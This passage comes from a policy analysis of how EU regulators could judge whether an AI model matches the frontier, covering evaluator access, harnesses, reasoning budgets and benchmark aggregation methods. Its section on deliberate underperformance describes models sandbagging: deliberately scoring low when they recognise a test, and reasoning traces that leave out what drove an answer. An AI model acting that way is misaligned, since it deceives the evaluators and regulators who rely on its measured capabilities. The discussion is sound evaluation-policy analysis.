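As well as testing a model themselves, signatories of the Code must have qualified independent evaluators test it, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model or the signatories cannot find suitable evaluators despite an early search. Independence does not guarantee good elicitation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time. It also notes that the Code calls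 for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Even experienced evaluators depend on the company for information. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation and expected capabilities as well as on its own results and the model's reasoning traces.

The AI Office is working on both problems. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, which the Office presented to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November 2026, announces a workshop for January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators have employee-like access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. Access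 to training data, the length of the evaluation and the right to publish are still undecided. Both projects concern models already in the class, but the same evaluators could show whether a provider's low-scoring model still scores low when tested competently.

Evaluators also need to know what the provider tried. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that companies decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. The Code partly fills this gap by requiring a signatory's report to the AI Office to describe how it elicited the model and to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. But a signatory can describe its method without explaining why it stopped there, and a provider that disputes its classification has no such reporting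 duty.

Five samples would usually reveal a common fault but could easily miss a rare one. If a fault spoils 40% of a model's answers, as R1's token limit may have done, at least one of five random samples will show it with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. If the fault spoils 5%, the probability is only 23%, and 5% of answers can be enough to decide whether two models match. The Commission should therefore ask a contesting provider for the full transcripts of its tests, which are easy to store and send.

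### When the reference had more help

A developer that launches a leading model wants it to look good, so it publishes the scores its own engineers got with their best effort. A contesting provider has the opposite incentive, so it will prefer a plain standard protocol for its own model. The table shows invented scores for two models on a software benchmark, each tested in three harnesses.

| Model | Generic harness (%) | Reference developer's harness (%) | Candidate provider's harness (%) |
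|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 62 | 75 | 66 |
| Candidate | 60 | 58 | 71 |

The candidate model scores 60% in the generic harness and 71% in its provider's own testing. The reference model scores 62% in an outside tester's run of the generic harness, and its published score is 75%. The candidate is two points behind if both models are scored in the generic harness, and four points behind if each gets credit for its best result. It is 15 points behind if the provider compares its generic score with the reference's published score, but nine points ahead if the Commission compares the provider's own score with the reference's generic score.

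Measured gains from harnesses range from nothing to about 50 points, so subtracting a typical gain from good elicitation cannot correct the reference's published score.

Another approach is to use the same standard protocol for both models. This takes little effort, is transparent, and can be done by anyone with ordinary customer access to the reference model. But the same protocol may not suit every model. Hobbhahn and colleagues ran the tests behind their table themselves, and R1 still scored below Llama 2 7B. Developers also train models for particular tools, so a harness that looks neutral may favour one company's models.

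The Commission could instead require equally strong elicitation of the reference model and the candidate. It will often have good evidence about the reference, because signatories must report how they elicited their models and the results. But those reports cover systemic risks, not general ability, and the candidate's provider could not check them fully because its right to see the file is subject to business secrecy.

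The best compromise is probably to run each model in every available harness, as in the table, and count its best score. With three harnesses and two models, that takes six runs. A full run of SWE-bench Verified with Claude Opus 5 cost roughly $645, so six runs at that price would cost about $3,900, which is small next to the cost of training a model. Counting the best score slightly inflates the result by rewarding lucky runs, but the effect should be similar for both models if they get the same number of tries. When a company does not let outsiders use its harness with rival models, the assessor has to use a well-built generic harness.

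An assessor does not always need all six runs. If the candidate under the plain protocol already matches the reference's best published score, more elicitation can only strengthen the finding. If it is 60 points behind and the transcripts show no truncated answers, refusals or tool errors, better prompting is very unlikely to close the gap. The extra work is worth doing for candidates between these two extremes.

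Article 3(64) refers to capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models but does not limit the candidate's capabilities in the same way. The natural reading is that the comparison is between what the candidate can actually do and what the most advanced models have been shown to do. A provider therefore cannot rely on the fact that nobody has yet obtained a higher score from its model. Since the provider also bears the burden when it contests the presumption, it should have to show that its low score is not the result of a weak test.

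### Deliberate underperformance

A provider that wants to stay out of the class could deliberately make its model worse at the chosen benchmarks or test it carelessly. Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that low scores harm a company's reputation with customers, and that statistical analysis or whistleblowers could reveal training on the test questions. They also argue that a detailed procedure leaves little room for careless testing on question-and-answer benchmarks, but accept that agent tests leave more.

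The reputational argument works only if the provider has to use the same scores for customers and for the Commission. Otherwise it could advertise its best results and submit poor ones with its notification. The Commission should therefore treat a provider's marketing claims as evidence and ask it to explain any difference from the scores it submitted. Reputation matters even less for a company that sells to a few clients who run their own tests. The proposal's stepwise procedure also makes it easier to underperform, because one low score at an early step can end the assessment.

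Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the regulator's score should prevail over the provider's if the regulator obtains "substantially better performance with the same methods" that the provider claimed to use. This is a good rule for false reports, which can also lead to a fine or reopen a decision that favoured the provider. But it does not cover a provider that truthfully reports a weak method, because the regulator would repeat that method and get the same low score. "Substantially" also needs a number, or at least a comparison with the normal variation between runs.

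The Commission could extend the rule so that a higher score also prevails when it comes from a better method that was publicly available and affordable when the provider notified. Limiting the rule to methods available at the time would mostly address the objection providers would raise, that no self-assessment would ever be safe because a regulator can always try harder. The Commission could also publish a reference harness and promise to accept results from it unless the transcripts show a fault.

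A model may also sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse in a test than it could, for instance because it has recognised the test and learned that a high score has consequences. The Code requires signatories to minimise this risk. Evaluators look for signs of sandbagging in the model's written reasoning, if the provider gives them access to it. Other warning signs are unexplained gaps between scores on similar tests and a large jump in scores after light fine-tuning. None of these checks is conclusive, since a gap may have another cause and written reasoning may leave out what led to an answer.

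The cause of a low score does not affect a finding of parity, whether an engineer was careless, the company kept the score low on purpose, or the model sandbagged. The Commission needs only a higher score that another tester can reproduce to set the low one aside. It would have to prove intent only to fine the provider for misleading it.

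## Reasoning modes and computing budgets at test time

Even with perfect elicitation, a model does not have a single score, because most leading models now let the user choose how much computation to spend on an answer. A model may offer several levels of "reasoning effort", from none to maximum. Each model therefore has a curve of benchmark scores against cost per task, and an assessor comparing two models has to decide which points on their curves to compare. The curves can cross if one starts high and flattens early while the other starts low and keeps rising, so the model that scores higher at ten cents a task may score lower at ten dollars.

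Published comparisons often give only one point from each model's curve of score against cost. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, Grok 4 scored roughly 16% at $2 to $4 per task and GPT-5 scored 9.9% at $0.73, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. Those figures do not show which model would have done better at the same price.

### What produces the curve

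The simplest way to use more computation at test time is longer reasoning, in which the model writes out and checks more intermediate steps before it answers. According to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a technical report for the research organisation GovAI, ten times more computation per answer can improve performance about as much as three to ten times more pre-training, though the gains often stop after a few orders of magnitude. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks in 55 fields, suggest that its gains flatten too. OpenAI reported a best score of 53.6, and its figures imply a score of 51.9 at medium effort.

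Parallel attempts are another way. The model tries a problem several times and then it, or the software around it, selects one answer. As with pass@5 scores, a model whose independent attempts each succeed 30% of the time will get at least one of eight right on about 94% of tasks. A customer needs a single answer, though, so the score depends on the selection:

- If the selector always recognises a right answer, the score rises from 30% to 94%.
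- If it finds the right answer in 70% of the cases where there is one, the score is 66%.
- If it picks at random, the score stays at 30%, for eight times the cost.

Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the actual gains are smaller. The arithmetic still explains why extra computation helps most where someone can check the answer, as Ord notes of certain mathematics and programming tasks. A larger budget may therefore change the verdict in programming but not in law. A related method revises one solution repeatedly instead of starting again. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, call this the "refinement loop" and consider it the defining theme of that year's ARC-AGI-2 competition.

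Context management, the way the harness handles what the model has already seen and thought, can shift the whole curve relating score to computing budget. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, in which a model scores well by solving the games in few moves. In the ordinary test setup, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move, and the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a rerun in which the model kept its earlier reasoning and the software summarised long conversations instead of cutting them off (compaction). The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the benchmark's co-founder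 François Chollet accepted that such settings were fair.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, ran both kinds of test when GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own context management, which for Astra meant preserved reasoning and compaction. The scores below for ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games and the total costs, rounded to the nearest $100, come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

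| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

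The harness mattered more than the effort setting. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. A rival that scored 60% in the Standard harness would be 2.7 points behind Astra's best result there and 39.9 points behind its best result overall.

The costs are also surprising, because maximum effort was the cheapest setting in both harnesses. A likely explanation is that a model that thinks less makes more moves, and each move adds the cost of rereading the game's history. An assessor therefore has to measure what each run cost and cannot infer it from the effort setting. Higher effort did not always produce higher scores either. "None" beat "low" by almost 18 points in the Standard harness, and "high" slightly beat "max" in the Provider Adapter. Some of this may be chance, since ARC Prize runs each test only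 once.

For a finding of parity, the Provider Adapter seems the better choice, because the AI Act compares what models can do and the reasoning that the harness preserves is the model's own work. Both models must then have comparable features. Chollet's condition, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, is a sensible limit. He accepts general settings that every customer can use and that nobody developed for the benchmark, and rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. He concedes that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but thinks this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost. That is enough for a leaderboard, whose readers can draw their own conclusions, but the Commission has to decide whether the models are at parity.

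Comparing scores from different harnesses is meaningless. When Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by the news site TNW, admits that TNW had made the same comparison. The claim in July that Sol's 38.3% beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2% also mixed harnesses, and it compared Sol's score on the public games with Opus 5's on the semi-private ones.

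### Four rules for comparing two curves

An assessor could turn two curves into a verdict in at least four ways:

- *Equal budget*: compare the models at one fixed cost per task.
- *Highest setting*: compare each model at the most powerful setting its provider offers, whatever it costs.
- *Setting sold to users*: compare the settings that ordinary customers get by default.
- *Curve up to a ceiling*: test each model at several settings up to a shared maximum cost, and compare the best score that each achieves.

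The scores in this example are invented. The reference has no $100 setting. Its customers get the $1 setting by default, and the candidate's customers get the $0.10 setting.

| Cost per task | Reference (%) | Candidate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 41 | 50 |
| $1 | 62 | 64 |
| $10 | 76 | 68 |
| $100 | Not offered | 77 |

The curves cross between $1 and $10, and the candidate's best score overtakes the reference's again at $100. The four rules split evenly:

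| Rule | Reference (%) | Candidate (%) | Does the candidate match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal budget of $1 | 62 | 64 | Yes |
| Highest setting | 76 | 77 | Yes |
| Setting sold to users | 62 | 50 | No |
| Curve up to a $10 ceiling | 76 | 68 | No |

Comparing models at an equal budget mostly measures efficiency, even though it looks fairest. A model that solves the same problems as the leader at three times the price has the same capability in any ordinary sense. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, at maximum effort, came within one point of Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from several benchmarks, at about a third of the cost. If Fable 5 were limited to Sol's $1.04 per task, it would probably score lower, and Sol might come out ahead. That result would be useful to customers, but it would understate what Fable 5 can do.

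Cost is also hard to measure. OpenAI put Sol's cost on the same index at roughly half of Fable 5's, not a third. ARC Prize uses public retail prices, which anyone can check but a company can change at any time. Counting tokens would avoid that problem, but a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. Counting operations would be best in principle, but usually only the provider could do it.

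The highest-setting rule comes closer to the definition, since developers like to publish their best results and those results make up much of what is "recorded". But providers decide which settings exist, so a company could hold back its most powerful mode until the Commission had accepted its arguments. The top setting may also be missing from the record. ARC Prize ran Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort, not at maximum, because the testing window was short (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). The highest setting also has no natural upper limit, because any customer can buy 100 answers to the same question and select one.

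OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings it uses in its own products, which it says best match real-world use. This fits the expected context of use, the guide to elicitation effort suggested earlier for general ability. But one model may have a free version, a subscription and a programming interface with different defaults, and a provider could lower a default to stay out of the class. According to Ord, OpenAI also charges ten times more for access to the versions that use the most computation. There may therefore be no typical customer. The rule works better as a minimum, because a provider can hardly dismiss a score as artificial if it sells the setting that produced it.

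The ceiling rule is the best of the four. It counts what a model can do, stops an extremely expensive run from deciding the case, and does not depend on the names of the settings or the order in which they score. Testing several settings also shows whether a different ceiling would change the verdict. In the example, a ceiling of $100 would change it by putting the candidate one point ahead. An official can then see that the case is close and that the choice of ceiling needs a reason.

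Someone still has to set the spending limit. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* is supposed to show only systems that cost less. All 12 of Astra's runs cost more, but ARC Prize published them anyway. A cap on the whole run also allows more spending per question on benchmarks with fewer questions. The JRC proposal suggests a rough limit of $1,000 for running a benchmark, which is about 8 cents for each of MMLU-Pro's 12,000 questions but about $5, or 60 times as much, for each of GPQA Diamond's 198.

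A spending ceiling per task avoids this. The price of skilled human work on the same task is a reasonable starting point, because few customers would pay more than that to use the model. Hazardous abilities need a higher ceiling, because someone who wants information about a weapon needs good answers to only a few questions and so may spend more on each. Ord makes a similar point about stolen models.

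The main practical objection is that testing is expensive. Astra's 12 runs cost about $358,500 for one model on one benchmark. An assessor can save most of that by testing two or three settings near the maximum and adding others only if the scores are close.

### What the law counts

The compute presumption covers computation used for training, including the generation of synthetic data. Computation used to answer customers' questions does not count, however much it is.

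Several researchers regard this as a serious gap. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviews the training thresholds in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and finds that none of them covers computation at the time of use. He relies partly on Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify four ways to build a frontier model below a training threshold. Three build on existing models, by fine-tuning a smaller one, reusing components or expanding a model. The fourth, spending far more computation on each answer, needs no extra training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) concludes that any measure of performance should include computation at the time of use, because developers can trade it against training.

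Ord suggests that a model trained with 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more computation per answer. At his rate of exchange between training computation and computation per answer, the same model would need only between 10 and about 125 times more per answer to match a model at the EU threshold. These figures assume that the gains do not flatten first. As evidence that the gains can continue, Ord cites OpenAI's o3, which could use 10,000 times more computation than o1-mini. But those are different models, so the comparison does not show that one model keeps improving over that whole range.

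Ansari's description is accurate for the presumption but goes too far for the Act as a whole. The definition in Article 3(64) does not limit how a model gains its capabilities, and it also applies below the compute threshold. A model that reaches the frontier only by thinking for an hour per question still has capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. The Code of Practice also requires signatories to take test-time compute into account. However, models below the threshold may go undetected because, on the Commission's reading, their providers have no duty to notify.

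Ord considers two ways to close it. Regulators could add a lower threshold, such as 10^24 operations, for models with extra training to make use of long reasoning, though he concedes that this would blur the clear line that makes thresholds useful. Or they could test capabilities directly with a generous computing budget, which he thinks is possible under the EU's Act but not under California's recent AI law. He would keep training thresholds, because models with large training runs also gain from extra computation and are likely to remain the most capable.

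The Act classifies models, not the software around them. This is a weak objection to counting results from longer reasoning, because the model generates every step. It is also weak for parallel attempts if the model selects the answer. The objection is stronger if outside software selects the answer, for example by running each program the model writes and keeping the one that works. Even then, the model wrote the program, and an attacker can also run each program and keep the one that breaks into a network.

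### When a provider adds a reasoning mode later

Suppose the candidate in the example exceeded the compute threshold, and its provider contested the presumption before the $100 mode existed, submitting scores for budgets of up to $10 per task. The Commission accepted that 68% did not match the reference's 76%. Six months later, the provider launched the $100 mode, which scored 77%.

The new mode is part of the existing model, because under paragraph 23 of the European Commission's Guidelines, a provider's later development belongs to the same model, even after release. The provider therefore cannot treat the mode as a separate model with its own, much smaller training run. The earlier decision still covers the model, but the facts behind that decision have changed.

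That triggers the duty in paragraph 42 to notify again after a substantial change, since a nine-point rise that takes the model past the reference is surely substantial. The duty also covers changes the provider knows are coming, so it could arise while the provider is still preparing the mode. The Commission may then change its acceptance to a rejection, "in which case the model becomes" one with systemic risk. That wording suggests that the duties start again from the new decision, although for an ordinary rejection they start, under paragraph 41, from the moment the model met the condition.

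Under paragraph 39, the second comparison should use the frontier at the time of the new notification. If the best rival has reached 85% by then, the candidate's 77% may no longer match it, and the provider gains from having waited.

Under paragraph 31, a provider that never had to notify must still monitor its training compute throughout the model's lifecycle, including any training that teaches the model to reason for longer. If a model took 8 × 10^24 operations to train and the new training adds 3 × 10^24, the total crosses the threshold and the provider must notify. But *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* reports that such training can improve performance significantly while using very little computation, so a model could reach the frontier without its provider having to notify.

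The hardest case is one in which the provider changes nothing but a customer finds, for example, that 100 parallel attempts raise the candidate model's score from 68% to 77%. The provider may then have to notify again because the Commission relied on "substantially incomplete" information, and paragraph 42 does not require the provider to be at fault. The provider would reply that paragraph 35 asks only for information available when it notified, and that no acceptance would be secure if a customer's later discovery could undo it.

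The Commission could avoid much of this argument by stating in each acceptance decision the cost ceiling it relied on. Results above the ceiling would then not reopen the case. It would also need to specify whether the ceiling is in money or in computation, because prices fall. If computation drops to a tenth of its price, those 100 attempts fall from $100 to $10 per task, and a score that was irrelevant on the day of the decision can come within a ceiling set in money even though the model has not changed.

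## Combining many benchmark scores into one judgement

Once an assessor has settled the tests, the elicitation and the computing budget, they still have to decide from two sets of scores whether one model matches or exceeds the other. The JRC proposal has the most developed method for doing this under the Act's definition. Hobbhahn and colleagues combine the scores into one weighted sum, derive the weights from data on many models, and compare the result with a reference model's. They leave open whether the method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

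### The JRC algorithm

The method has five steps:

1. *Build a table.* The regulator keeps a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, covering weak models as well as strong ones. The worked example has 33 models and four benchmarks.
2. *Standardise the columns.* From each score, subtract the column's average, then divide by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. A value of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average model, whichever test it comes from.
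3. *Run a principal component analysis* on the standardised table, and keep the first component.
4. *Convert the component into weights* that apply to raw scores, so that a provider can enter its own results without the table.
5. *Draw a line.* The regulator picks a model that it considers to be on the border of the class, and that model's score becomes the threshold.

Principal component analysis is easiest to picture with two benchmarks. Each model is a point on a graph, with its MMLU-Pro score on one axis and its GPQA Diamond score on the other. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other, so the points form a long, thin cloud that slopes upwards. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. A model's position along it is a single number, a weighted sum of its scores, and no other direction keeps more of the differences between models.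 The second component is the longest direction at right angles to the first. The method is the same with four benchmarks, but the cloud has four dimensions and each later component is at right angles to all the earlier ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret the first component as "general capabilities".

For their four benchmarks, the result is:

Score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

Here M, G, L and H are a model's scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, MATH level 5 and HumanEval, as fractions, so 73.5% is 0.735. GPQA Diamond has the largest weight only because the 33 models' scores are less spread out on it, with a standard deviation of about 15 points against 24 on HumanEval, so each point counts for more. Before the conversion to raw scores, the four tests' shares of the weight are nearly equal, from 0.233 for HumanEval to 0.264 for MMLU-Pro.

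Hobbhahn and colleagues want the benchmarks to be as diverse as possible, but their weighting works against this. The first component gives more weight to tests that rank the models similarly. A test whose scores were unrelated to the others would get a weight near zero, so adding a test of a very different skill would hardly change the result.

### Two models on either side of the line

Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, scored 0.94 and fell just below the illustrative line of early 2025, GPT-4o's 0.99.

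| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o | Mistral Large | Effect on Mistral Large's total, relative to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 0.697 | −0.099 |
| GPQA Diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 0.419 | −0.065 |
| MATH level 5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 0.556 | +0.184 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 0.866 | −0.071 |
| Score | | 0.98 | 0.93 | −0.051 |

The totals are about 0.015 below the published ones because the printed weights are rounded, but the gap is the same. Mistral Large scored eight points higher on competition mathematics and two to four points lower on everything else. Three or four more correct answers on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions would have put it in the class.

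The score has a low maximum of 4.90, which requires perfect results on all four tests (2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30 + 1.98 − 5.25). OpenAI's o3-mini already scored 3.11 in the example. The four tests are now close to saturation, and a model that combined the best scores given earlier for each would reach about 4.48, leaving about 0.4 for all future progress.

The choice of reference model matters more than the weights. Eight of the other 32 models pass the threshold set by GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues say that OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference by July 2025. Neither is in their table, but o1-preview is, with a score of 2.79, and only o3-mini scores higher. At each six-monthly review, the regulator would reset the threshold to separate the weakest of the "most advanced" models from the strongest of the rest, but the formula cannot be used to identify which models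 are the most advanced.

### The simplified and tiered versions

Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version for a wide audience. It puts every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average. The weights can come from the principal component analysis, which gives each benchmark almost exactly a quarter, or the authority can choose them. They expect this to lose very little accuracy. In their table, a plain average puts the same eight models above GPT-4o, with Mistral Large at 63.5% against 63.8%.

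Even a small change in the weights the authority chooses can determine whether a model passes. If the authority raised the weight of mathematics from 25% to 29% and split the rest equally, Mistral Large would pass. The Act does not specify a weight for mathematics, so the authority should fix the weights before it sees the candidate's scores.

The tiered version starts with the 65% cut-off on MMLU-Pro. The second step drops models that score below 40% on GPQA Diamond and 45% on MATH level 5, and only the remaining models take the expensive tests and get an overall score. The tiers can give a different result from the formula they are meant to simplify. A model with 64% on MMLU-Pro and 90% on the other three tests would fail the first step, although its overall score would be 3.21, higher than o3-mini's.

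### Stable rankings and unstable verdicts

To test the method, Hobbhahn and colleagues altered the data and measured how much the ranking changed using Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Tau is 1 if every pair of models stays in the same order and −1 if every pair is reversed. The 33 models form 528 pairs, so each value of tau corresponds to a number of swapped pairs.

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau | Swapped pairs |
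|---|---|---|
| Random noise of 2.5 points on each score | 0.966 | 9 |
| Random noise of 5 points | 0.913 | 23 |
| Random noise of 10 points | 0.818 | 48 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.913 to 0.932 | 18 to 23 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.799 to 0.883 | 31 to 53 |

The paper gives two values of tau for the largest noise, 0.721 and 0.818. The lower value is probably left over from an earlier version, because untied rankings of 33 models cannot produce it. Removing models at random gave an average tau of 0.978 with 20 models removed and 0.813 with 30 removed. The paper concludes that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, but calls the analysis preliminary.

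These tests measure agreement across the whole ranking, but a provider needs to know whether its model matches or exceeds the reference model. Tau gives every pair equal weight, and most of the 528 pairs are easy to order, such as o3-mini against an 8-billion-parameter model. Classification depends only on the pairs that include the reference model, especially those with the few candidates close to it. A ranking can therefore keep 95% of its pairs in order even if every pair that changes order includes the reference model.

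Mistral Large shows how easily this happens. With the published weights held fixed, removing MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond or HumanEval puts it above GPT-4o, while removing mathematics, its best subject, leaves it below. Removing HumanEval changes the overall ranking least of the four (a tau of 0.932), but still reverses this verdict. Removing MMLU-Pro also puts GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, above GPT-4o. These results don't account for error in the scores themselves.

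Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge most of the example's other weaknesses. They call it a proof of concept with "many known failures", such as DeepSeek-R1's score. The first component explains 69% of the variance in the table, the second 18% and the third 6%, so a score based only on the first ignores almost a third of the differences between models. They estimated a few missing results from the pattern in the rest, which makes a table look more uniform than it is. Both Llama 2 models have 39.3% on GPQA Diamond, exactly the column's average, so those two entries are probably estimates. The example also leaves out both agent benchmarks that the proposal recommends, so it doesn't measure whether a model can carry out long tasks.

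### Counting matches

Under any sensible rule, a model that beats the reference model on every benchmark passes, whatever the weights, and one that loses on every benchmark fails unless the rule allows a margin. Otherwise, the choice of rule matters only when results are mixed. In the JRC table, four models match or beat GPT-4o on all four benchmarks, 17 do so on none, and the result for the other 11 depends on the rule.

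| Rule, with GPT-4o as the reference | Models that pass, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Match on every benchmark | 4 |
| Match on at least three | 6 |
| JRC score, or a plain average | 8 |
| Match on at least two | 10 |
| Match on at least one | 15 |

If a model must match the frontier on every benchmark, one small weakness disqualifies it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's JRC score of 2.10 is more than twice GPT-4o's, but it fails this rule because it scored 86.0% on HumanEval, below GPT-4o's 90.2%. Requiring a match on only one benchmark is too lenient. It admits Llama 3 8B, a small model that beat GPT-4o by 0.1 points in mathematics, and Llama 2 7B, whose mathematics score of 73.3% is almost certainly wrong, since it scored 8.3% on MMLU-Pro.

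Requiring a set number of matches applies the range reading, and it is the best counting rule for a model with uneven capabilities. It can pass a model with a low weighted score or fail one with a high score. If two matches are enough, GPT-4o mini passes because it narrowly beat GPT-4o in science and mathematics, though its JRC score was only 0.80. If three are required, Gemini 1.5 Flash fails with two, despite a JRC score of 1.34.

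Counting also ignores the size of each gap. A one-point shortfall and a 30-point shortfall both count as failures, so small changes near the reference's scores can reverse several results at once. Evaluators have to group related tests into domains before counting, as in the earlier example of the coding model.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Two independent organisations already publish single scores for leading models, and the Commission could borrow either method. The Epoch Capabilities Index comes from Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain its method, which resembles item response theory, the statistics behind many school and psychological tests. It gives each model *m* a capability C and each benchmark *b* a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts the model's score as

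score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty should score about 73%, and one a full unit above it 88%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the published results.

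Epoch AI's method has two advantages over the JRC method. First, it doesn't require every model to have taken the same tests, which matters because older benchmarks disappear and newer ones lack results for older models. The original data had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. Second, the scale has no ceiling, because Epoch AI can keep adding harder tests.

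When a model's results are uneven across benchmarks, the index still gives it the single capability value that fits them best. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores even if they are very capable in their own domain. Ho and colleagues concede that a single number cannot really capture capability, and chose it for simplicity. In their data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. A coding benchmark and the index would therefore place the two models at different distances from the frontier.

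The index would need changes before a legal threshold could be based on it. Epoch AI refits all the values together whenever new results arrive, so a model's score can change without anyone retesting it. A model needs results on only four benchmarks, so a provider could publish only its favourable results, though Epoch AI's own test runs reduce this problem. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, paid for the research behind it. Epoch AI owns the index and the code is public, but a competitor that narrowly lost its case would probably cite the funding.

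### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis uses a weighted average with weights set by people. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each worth 25%, so a ten-point lead in coding exactly cancels a ten-point shortfall in science.

In a snapshot of version 5.0 published by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general, with a total of 26.0. The total doesn't show that the model's score for knowledge work is about three times its score for science.

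The weights also change between versions. In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis gave 30% each to agents and general ability and 20% each to coding and scientific reasoning. The categories have since changed, but if knowledge work takes the place of agents, the old weights would give Mistral Large 4 a total of 28.1. A rival with 27 in every category would be ahead of it under the new weights and behind it under the old ones. The tests change too, so scores from different versions are not comparable. Claude Fable 5 led version 4.1 in June 2026 with a score of 60 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but that score cannot serve as a threshold for version 5. A regulator would have to name a version and keep testing models on it.

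AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects that accounts for 15% of the index, would be hard to defend in a dispute. Its results are Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1, so 100 extra Elo points add 0.75 points to the index. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge many of these comparisons. Using three companies' models reduces favouritism towards any one of them, but a smaller provider could still object that its competitors' models had graded its own.

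### A separate line for each domain

An assessor could also set a threshold in each domain without combining the domains into one score. Some of the necessary scores exist. Epoch AI publishes separate versions of its index for software engineering and mathematics. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes scores for individual professions, weighted by how often real tasks in the field require each ability. The finance and accounting index, for instance, gives 30% of its weight to office projects and 25% to business knowledge.

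This rule shows where a model is strong and where it is weak. Suppose the threshold were 40 in each category of the Intelligence Index and 40 for the total. Mistral Large 4 would match the frontier in knowledge work but not in the other three categories, and it would fail on the total. The official still has to decide how many domains are enough, so the rule becomes a count of matches, with better evidence for each.

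Judging by domain requires many tests, because a domain with a single benchmark inherits all that benchmark's faults and the domains must not share tests. If the same result counted in three domains, a model with one lucky score would count as matching the frontier in all three. Both of the evaluations behind those finance weights, for example, also count towards the main Intelligence Index, under knowledge work and general ability.

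### One general ability or several

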